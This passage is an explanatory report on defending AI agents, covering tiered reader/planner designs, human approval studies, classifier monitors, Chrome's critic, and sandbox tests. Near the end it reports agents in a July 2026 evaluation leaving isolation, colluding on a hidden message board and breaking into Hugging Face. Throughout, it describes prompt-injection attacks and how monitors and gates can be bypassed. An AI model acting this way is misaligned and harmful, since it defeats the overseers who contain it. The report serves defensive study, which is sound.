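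The decision module also rejects any landing site that isn't on the list. A sign on a crowded roof might still cause the vision-language model to classify the roof as safe for landing, but the drone won't land there unless someone has approved the site.

The engineers can trust the landing controller because they can verify it. They can measure the braking in flight tests, inspect the short program, and prove that the drone stops in time from every permitted state, whatever command the vision-language model sends. The program's small size makes this work easier, but the engineers still have to do it.

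Helix 02's System 0 has 10 million parameters, which makes it 700 times smaller than the vision-language model in the original Helix. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure trained it in more than 200,000 parallel simulations but describes no formal verification. The simulations are evidence that it works in similar conditions, but they don't prove that it will never make the robot fall. The old code would have been hard to prove correct too. A large learned model can be safer in practice than a small one if a verified controller limits what it can do.

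A verified controller has limits of its own:

- The proof depends on the sensors. If an attacker uses a false satellite-navigation signal to shift the drone's estimated position by 50 m, the assumption that e is at most 1.5 m fails.
- Someone has to state the danger as a rule. A surveyed roof may be full of people today, and judging that was a reason for using a vision-language model in the first place. If the engineers add a camera that detects people, an attacker can try to fool it with altered objects.
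- Some attacks break no safety rule. A police drone that follows the wrong car can stay within every limit on speed and location.
- An attacker may want the fallback to happen. A sign that lures the drone towards a forbidden area could force a landing at a predictable place, and Burbano and colleagues count an aborted mission as a successful attack.

The method also needs a safe state that the machine can reach. A car can usually brake, and a brake triggered by the measured distance to the obstacle should have stopped the robot car in the CHAI test regardless of the text on the sign. A walking humanoid can't just freeze mid-step, and in Helix 02 the part that keeps it from falling is itself a learned network.

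### Which security tests are missing

Separating perception from action can limit a robot or vehicle to a fixed list of actions, and a verified controller can keep those actions within physical limits. Neither can ensure that the system understands the scene correctly. There is also little evidence about how well either protects against a deliberate attacker.

Figure reports no attacks on Helix or Helix 02, so its results don't show whether a misleading sign would change the latent vector enough to change the robot's movements. The CHAI results don't show this either, because the models in those tests gave their decisions in words. Burbano and colleagues cite earlier attacks on robotic models that produce movements directly, but describe them as using text input, not signs in the scene.

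CHAI also tested no defences. A useful experiment would run the same robot with and without a separate reader, and with and without a verified controller, against signs and altered objects designed to attack each version. It would have to count collisions, forced shutdowns, and actions that were wrong but physically safe. It should also compare a small and a large reader from the same model family, because neither CHAI nor HAM3 shows whether having a small model look at the scene first makes a robot any more secure.

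## Does human approval catch what the tiers miss?

A reader model can return the wrong bank account number in a valid format, and a planner that never sees the invoice will send the payment there. A clerk who knows the supplier might notice the error, so designers of tiered systems often leave some decisions to a person. Fides, for example, can refer a tool call that breaks its policy to the user instead of refusing it. How much this helps depends on what the person sees and how carefully they check it.

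### Four points at which a person can decide

| Decision | What the person sees | Could an attacker have shaped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan before the agent reads untrusted input | The steps, without most of the values | No, if the planner has seen only trusted text |
| Supply a missing critical value | A question, such as which account to pay | Not the question, but possibly the place where the person looks for the answer |
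| Approve a single action | The action and its values | Yes, if any value came from untrusted input |
| Review input that a gate has blocked | The suspicious document | Yes, all of it |

People approve a plan before an attacker has had any influence. The clerk can remove a step from the invoice assistant's plan, but can't know that the invoice will list 9,400 euros instead of 940. Long plans are also hard to check. CaMeL-NOVA's plans for screen tasks averaged 213 lines, and few people would read that much for a simple request like a weather forecast.

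When COBRA asks the user for a missing value, the user may take the answer from an untrusted source. If the clerk copies the account number from the invoice, for example, an untrusted value enters the plan as a trusted one.

Approving single actions is the most common arrangement, and the only one of the four in which the person sees the final values. Reviewing blocked input is the most exposed to attack, because an attacker may have written everything on the page. If the gate mostly blocks legitimate documents, the reviewer also gets used to releasing whatever it blocks. Text shown for approval can also be misleading.

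### The case for asking, and Willison's prediction

Google's 2025 paper on agent security, by Díaz, Kern and Olive, makes human control its first principle. Willison (2025) quotes it at length in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*. Every agent should have identifiable people who control it, and the system must be able to tell their instructions from all other input. The agent should get explicit confirmation before a critical or irreversible action, such as a large payment, a mass deletion or a change to security settings. Google gives both security and accountability as reasons.

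Google doesn't want agents to ask the user about every action. In its design, a policy engine checks each action against fixed rules. One example rule blocks purchases above $500 and requires the user's approval for those between $100 and $500. Another stops an agent from sending external email after it has read data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves.

In his 2023 article on the Dual LLM pattern, Willison called human approval the best defence then available, but expected constant requests to cause "dialog fatigue". Users want an assistant to remove tedium, so they would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the safeguard was "likely to catastrophically fail". Approving low-risk actions automatically also made him nervous, because attackers look for cases that a statistical judgement gets wrong. Two years later, he liked Google's policy engine because it prompts the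 user only when a rule requires it, but he remained sceptical of Google's second layer, which uses AI models to judge risk.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the largest published record of human approval decisions. In manual mode, it asks users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

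Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of individual requests. The low rejection rate for requests doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the difference is better evidence that they pay attention than that they can spot attacks.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run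 a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 people to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline Willison had predicted. But fatigue isn't the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers didn't refuse the command even early on.

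Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%), a gain of about half a percentage point. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have checked less carefully than a developer protecting a real database would.

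### Do fewer requests make people more careful?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports a less favorable result for designs that ask for approval less often. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

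One group had to approve every action. For the second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participants. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Design | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
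| Model filters the requests | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

In the second group, the model sent participants all seven overreach actions and only three legitimate ones for approval, so most of the requests deserved a refusal. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Even for private data, where every action in the study was overreach, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

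Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which some users might welcome. Excluding that call lowers the group's approval rate for overreach from 40% to 32%. The study also involved no attacker, and 18 actions are probably too few to show much fatigue. Yan warns that the designs differed in several ways, so the results can't show why the people with their own rules approved more.

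Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. They read plain descriptions that included the amount or recipient, while the testers read commands. More than a third of the actions the participants supervised were overreach, while each tester saw one dangerous command in a session. Neither study shows how much each difference matters.

### Supervising an agent on a screen

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. The paper reports that supervision made people less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, a perfect score with and without supervision in four, and a worse result in two.

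This result is partly due to Operator, which in an earlier phase had avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On those five tasks, people avoided the manipulation 54% of the time when supervising Operator and 33% when working alone. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so these averages are rough.

Participants almost always checked an action when Operator explicitly asked them to. At other times they tended to follow what it was doing and overlook the rest of the page. This somewhat supports asking users to check at selected moments, although the improvement also came from people abandoning tasks when the agent did something unexpected.

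Looking harder may not be enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output sometimes had defects that weren't visible. They were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, and others misinterpreted evidence of it. Similarly, a clerk can study an invoice for ten minutes and still miss a false account number that only the supplier register would reveal.

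*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that their monitoring of agents varied with perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue. The practitioners wanted to know whether an action matched their request and whether they could undo it, which a bare "allow" button doesn't show.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which AI classifiers make most permission decisions. The company released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

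Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. Narrow rules set by the user also still apply, but auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost any command.
2. A fast classifier examines every other action and gives a one-word answer. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it blocks, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
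4. If the action remains blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person. If nobody is there to ask, it stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content that tools return, so text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. This resembles the separation between a reader and a planner, except that the agent still reads the page and can be hijacked. A separate detector scans incoming content and adds a warning if it finds a likely injection. Because the classifier's input is limited, it can't check whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

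| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data-theft attempts missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. There are only 52 examples of overeager actions, in which the agent exceeds its authority while trying to help, so the true miss rate for these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the examples were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch some overeager actions. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

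In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the change's history. Asking the user at that point could be worth the interruption, because the user knows best what the instruction meant.

The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three current Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no room to improve it. The attackers had also prepared their attacks against an older model.

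In a comparison of real sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The comparison covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

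### Measuring how often an agent has to ask

Labels that track where data came from can also reduce approval requests. If a trusted user's instructions fully determine an action, software can let it run without asking anyone or relying on a model's judgement. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* presents PRUDENTIA, a Microsoft agent built on Fides, and two measures of how much approval an agent needs.

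Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of approvals required across the tasks an agent completes, with one approval for each tool call that fails the policy check. The task completion rate at k (TCR@k) is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, which need 0, 1 and 3 approvals, and fails the fourth. Its HITL load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%.

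PRUDENTIA gives its planner the data's labels and the rules for each tool, so that the planner can choose steps that need no approval. The planner can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

The table shows the average HITL load on AgentDojo with three different models. The last column gives TCR@0 with GPT-5.

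| Agent | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-5 | Completed without approval, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential action | 59.4 | 48.2 | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Same agent with origin labels | 39.4 | 32.4 | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| Fides | 7.8 | 18.8 | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 23.8 | 16.4 | 7.3 | 72.7% |

The first two rows show the effect of the labels alone, because both agents complete the same share of tasks. The labels removed 22% to 34% of the approvals, depending on the model. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed 86% fewer approvals than the basic agent. It also completed more tasks when approvals were unlimited (80% compared with 72%).

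With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed three times as many approvals as Fides, contrary to the paper's claim that it consistently needs fewer than every alternative. Fides completed somewhat fewer tasks in that test, though, and human-in-the-loop (HITL) load favours agents that fail because it excludes failed tasks. PRUDENTIA also cost roughly 4 to 10 times as much per task with GPT-4o as the basic agent with labels.

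On the web benchmark WASP, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, while the basic agent averaged 1.0 to 3.65 per task. The user only wanted to comment on or upvote a post, so the planner never had to read the untrusted text.

These measures count requests but not how well people answer them. The researchers counted requests in runs without attacks and assumed that people would stop any harmful action they were asked to approve. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do this. Endorsement also makes each wrong answer more dangerous, because if the user overlooks one malicious instruction in the email, the agent can carry out all the actions that follow from it without asking again. The paper leaves the design of the request to future work but suggests showing people where the data came from.

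### An example with 100 actions

Suppose an agent takes 100 consequential actions in one session, and the clerk has to approve each one. An attacker has caused one of these actions, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. Using Anthropic's figures for illustration, assume the clerk has a 17% chance of catching the harmful action if it is among the first 50 and a 5% chance if it comes later. The clerk's overall chance of catching it is (17% + 5%) / 2 = 11%.

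Now suppose 80 of the actions skip review because their origin labels show that they depend only on trusted data. The harmful action depends on the attacker's text, so it is among the 20 that the clerk still reviews. The clerk sees it before tiring and has a 17% chance of catching it.

The clerk also has more time for each request. In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that rate, 100 decisions take about 13 minutes. Spending the same time on 20 decisions would allow 40 seconds for each, which could be enough to look up an account in the supplier register. If that check raised the chance of catching the harmful action to 50%, asking less often would make the clerk more than four times as effective.

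A filter can make mistakes too. Let p be the chance that the person catches a harmful action when asked about everything, q the chance when asked only about selected actions, and m the share of harmful actions that the filter lets through without asking. Asking less often protects more if

(1 − m) × q > p

With p = 11% and q = 17%, the filter could let through up to about 35% of harmful actions before the clerk would catch more by reviewing every action. The inequality can also fail, as it did in Yan's results. The filter there let through no overreach (m = 0), but people blocked 53.9% of it with fewer requests, compared with 59.6% when asked about everything. Fewer requests help only if people spend the time they save on checking the remaining ones and have something reliable to check them against.

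The company may not need to ask the clerk to approve all 20 actions. If a fixed rule limits payments to accounts in the register, the clerk only has to confirm the account details of new suppliers.

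## Do deployed agents separate their tiers, and what has it achieved?

Most tiered designs are still research prototypes. In May 2026, McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools) had adopted the Dual LLM pattern or CaMeL. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, and said that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed.

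This still seems broadly true in late 2026, but two major products, Claude Code in auto mode and Google Chrome, use a related arrangement. Their planner reads untrusted content, and a second model that doesn't read it checks the planner's actions. For the other four harnesses, McKerchar's statement remains the best evidence.

### Chrome's shielded critic

Chrome's agent runs on Google's Gemini model. It can open pages, click and type in a browser where the user may already be logged in to a bank or an email account. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes for Chrome's security team that the planner is inherently vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads web pages to decide what to do next. Google trains the planner to resist known attacks and surrounds it with other protections:

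- A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it can only approve or reject. After a rejection, the planner gets feedback and tries again.
- Origin sets limit which websites the agent can use for a task. An origin is roughly one website.
- The agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a stored password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages.
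- A classifier scans each page for injections while the planner works, and blocks actions that rely on content it has flagged.

Parker says that the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic, but Chrome reverses their arrangement. In Willison's pattern, the model that reads the attacker's text has no tools, whereas in Chrome that model chooses the actions and the shielded model can only veto them. Chrome's planner can therefore respond to whatever appears on the page, unlike CaMeL-NOVA's. But Chrome gives up control-flow integrity, because an attacker who hijacks the planner can take any action that the critic and the other layers allow.

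Suppose a clerk asks Chrome to pay the latest invoice in a supplier's portal, and text on the page gives the attacker's account number. The agent proposes a payment, as the clerk requested, so the critic could recognise the fraud only if it had the correct account number from the clerk or another trusted source. If the agent pauses before paying, as it is designed to, the clerk has to notice the wrong number.

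Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly". A hijacked planner still writes the proposed action. If the metadata includes any free text from the planner, an attacker could use it to try to persuade the critic.

The origin sets extend the browser's same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. An agent that can use every open site could get around this policy by carrying data between them. Google's design therefore has one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. A gating function that doesn't see web content decides which origins are relevant to the task.

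With both lists in force, Chrome would hide an advert served from an unrelated origin, so a fake cookie banner inside it would never reach the planner. A malicious review on a shop's own page would still reach the planner, because it has the same origin as the shop. Google's first version was simpler and tracked only the origins where the agent may both read and act.

### What the evidence on Chrome shows

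Google attacks its own agent with automatically generated malicious sites and uses the attack success rate to guide changes, but Parker doesn't give the rate. Google also offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach the agent's security boundaries. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an update for Chrome's business customers from 4 August, describes the same critic, limits on origins and confirmations. Berschadski says the critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly", but gives no figures for how often it does so or rejects legitimate actions.

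The most detailed independent test covers the rules on access between sites. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with built-in or added agents in late January and early February. They placed a frame from one origin inside a page from another and asked each agent about the page, and Chrome's agent read the frame.

An attacker could exploit this by buying an advert on a page that shows private information. The advert tells the agent to copy the surrounding page into a form, which sends the information to the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this kind of attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in agent mode. They found that the same attack could work on Chrome if an injection succeeded, but their own simple injection failed, which they attribute to the model's training. They weren't trying to develop sophisticated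 injections, so this failure is weak evidence of how well Chrome would resist one.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how Google decides which origins are relevant, or whether malicious input could influence that decision. They recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In August, CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that the security company Zenity Labs had demonstrated vulnerabilities that let attackers hijack the agents in leading AI browsers, including Gemini in Chrome.

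None of this evidence isolates the critic's contribution. A useful test would run the same adaptive attacks with the critic on and off, and count the legitimate actions it vetoed.

### C1's split agents

Some smaller companies say they keep untrusted text away from the planner. C1 uses agents to approve or deny requests for access to a company's systems. The person making a request may be an attacker, and can write in the "reason" field that the matter is urgent and the agent must approve it immediately.

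In *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, C1's own undated account, Querna describes how the company separates quarantined agents from privileged ones. Quarantined agents read the request and usually turn it into a category or another structured choice. They have no tool for approving anything. Privileged agents make the decision without seeing the original text. The privileged agent for access reviews might have four tools, for reading a task, approving or denying it, reassigning it, and updating its policy. C1 logs every action and passes failed tasks to people.

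Querna claims that even a fully compromised quarantined agent "has nowhere to go". This is true of the agent's tools, but if the agent classifies a suspicious reason for requesting access as a routine business need, the privileged agent may grant the request. C1 also sometimes passes on a summary instead of a category, and the summary could carry an injection. Querna reports no attack success rate or error rate.

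### Archestra's change of design

Archestra sells a security layer that sits between a company's agents and their models, so the agents don't have to change. In Archestra's October 2025 announcement, *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*, Iskhakov (2025) compares the layer's original design to the board game *Guess Who?*. The main agent can't see an untrusted document, but it can ask a quarantined model multiple-choice questions about it. The quarantined model answers only with an option number.

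In Iskhakov's example, a GitHub issue mentions a typo and contains a hidden instruction to publish the company's secret keys. The main agent receives answers to four questions: whether the issue contains a request, which of five types the request is, whether it mentions specific files, and whether it is urgent. If the other three questions have two options each, there are 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible sets of answers, or about 5.3 bits, which is far too little to carry the hidden instruction. However, the answers show only that someone wants a change to the documentation, and the main agent would need the typo's location to fix it.

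Archestra stored details such as names outside the main agent's context until the final response, and asked a person when the questions weren't enough. Iskhakov says this was rare but gives no figures. The announcement describes one attack and reports no measurements of completed tasks.

Archestra has since changed its approach. Its documentation page *Guardrails*, as of late November 2026, describes a beta policy engine that checks every tool call against rules. Like Microsoft's Fides, the engine uses labels for trust and for who may see the data, but it attaches them to the whole session. For example, reading an internal document limits the session's audience to people inside the organization, so the engine then blocks the agent from publishing a blog post. The labels can only become stricter during a session.

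The quarantined model remains one of several ways to unblock an agent. The agent can have a subagent read a risky document and reply in a strict JSON format, and a reply that fits the format doesn't lower the session's trust. Archestra says injected instructions can't get back to the agent this way. This holds only if the JSON fields can't contain sentences, which they could in Cheng and Tsao's OpenClaw test.

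Archestra also says its engine decides by rules "not by asking another model". But under the starting policy, a fast model such as Claude Haiku labels shell commands and every tool that no rule covers. An attacker who manipulates that model could make the engine apply its rules to a false label.

### What four open agents protect

OpenClaw and similar agents have even less separation. Pirch and colleagues tested four of them and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context. The four included IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation of OpenClaw; Nanobot, which keeps its code deliberately small; and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

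The researchers tried 16 attacks, some through a malicious skill and others through messages to the agent. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. For each agent, the table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
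| Isolation between users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on communication | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxes, which limit the files and other resources a program can reach, made the clearest difference. OpenClaw doesn't use one by default and failed all five sandbox tests, while the other three agents together failed two of 15. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but Pirch and colleagues turned it on, as its documentation recommends. Isolation was much weaker. On every agent, one user could extract another user's session, and an attacker could make the agent send unauthorised messages.

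The main tests used an open Qwen model. When the researchers repeated them on IronClaw with the stronger Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, those models also carried out most of the attacks, some after rewording. The attacks target the software around the model, so the results don't show how many a separate reader model would have stopped.

### Permissions outside the model

A company doesn't need a second model to limit what an agent can do. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports September 2026 guidance by Gee Rittenhouse and three specialists from Amazon Web Services, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that "the model is never the control" and recommend enforcing permissions at two points.

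The first place to enforce access limits is before data reaches the model. If a clerk may see only invoices from one region, the database should apply that limit to the agent's queries too. Then, if an injection makes the agent request every invoice, the database returns only those the clerk could already open.

The second is at each tool call, where a policy engine should refuse any call that no rule allows. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this default-deny approach the most critical pattern for securing agents. One such rule limits the invoice assistant to accounts in the supplier register. A person should review high-impact actions, however confident the model is.

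McKerchar recommends similar treatment for passwords and access keys. A separate process holds the key and adds it when the agent calls a tool, so the model never sees it. If the agent can still choose the address of the request, it could have the key sent to an attacker. McKerchar therefore prefers tools that fix the address and format in advance, but in May he found no single project that fully provided this.

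Software rules can replace a second model where a limit can be stated exactly. They are easy to check, and the wording of an invoice can't override them. But they can't establish whether the company ordered the goods on the invoice, or whether an email fits what the user asked for. A reader or critic can help with those questions, and the rules limit the damage if it gives the wrong answer, although a hijacked agent could still pay a registered supplier for goods that never arrived.

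### What a separation of duties blocked, and what it cost

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off. Separation of duties is an old accounting principle under which the person who proposes a payment can't also approve it. In Jing's system, an agent proposes an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules. An executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

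Each approval works only once and applies only to the exact contents of the file that will run. The gate records a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and the executor checks that the file still matches it before running the file. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless script and then replace its contents. The system blocked 61.3% of such tampering attacks without the executor's check and 90.3% with it.

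Jing then tested 117 bypass attacks and 54 legitimate tasks. A bypass attack disguises a dangerous command, for example by writing a protected file's location in an unusual way.

| Configuration | Bypass attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate and executor | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate and executor, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

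The sandbox stopped 27 more of the 117 attacks but also refused six of the 54 legitimate tasks. Jing attributes these refusals to the gate and the sandbox allowing the agent to write in different areas, so better configuration might allow some of these tasks to run.

Whether the sandbox is worth using depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. If one in 1,000 operations is a bypass attack, the sandbox would prevent about 0.23 successful attacks and refuse about 111 legitimate operations per 1,000. It would be worth using if a successful attack did more than about 480 times as much harm as a refusal. That is plausible if the attack deletes a company's records and a refusal wastes a minute of an employee's time.

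The 7.7% figure also makes the system look safer than it is. The final configuration permitted 23% of undisguised dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files. But Jing counts a request for approval as permission, so a careful person might have stopped some of these.

The figures for the sandbox come from a model of its behaviour. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, five of the 66 that could be evaluated took effect (7.6%), but none of the five was among the attacks the model had predicted would succeed. One of the five deleted a file outside the permitted area, because the sandbox restricted deletions on only one drive.

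Jing also tried simply instructing three models to seek approval before dangerous actions. Bypass attacks succeeded 89.8% of the time with Claude Opus 5 and 100% of the time with GPT-6 Astra. These figures overstate the models' failures because they again include cases where the model asked for approval. Astra asked in about a third of all its calls. The comparison supports enforcing approval in software, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the instruction that often.

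### When the agent exceeds its own authority

Jing's threat model includes an agent that acts against its operator without any outside attacker. The Dual LLM pattern assumes an uncompromised planner, so it offers no protection if the planner exceeds its authority on its own.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

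No outsider had planted an instruction, so a reader model would have had no hostile input to keep from the planner. A critic like Chrome's might have helped, because it compares actions with the user's goal regardless of what prompted them. But it would have had to distinguish an unauthorised break-in from the hacking that the evaluation called for.

Limits on network access don't depend on that judgement, and could have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face whatever their reasons. But these agents were already supposed to be isolated, so such limits need testing against agents that try to get around them. Jing's study leaves out collusion between agents, and a gate that checks each agent's actions separately could miss an attack split among several agents.
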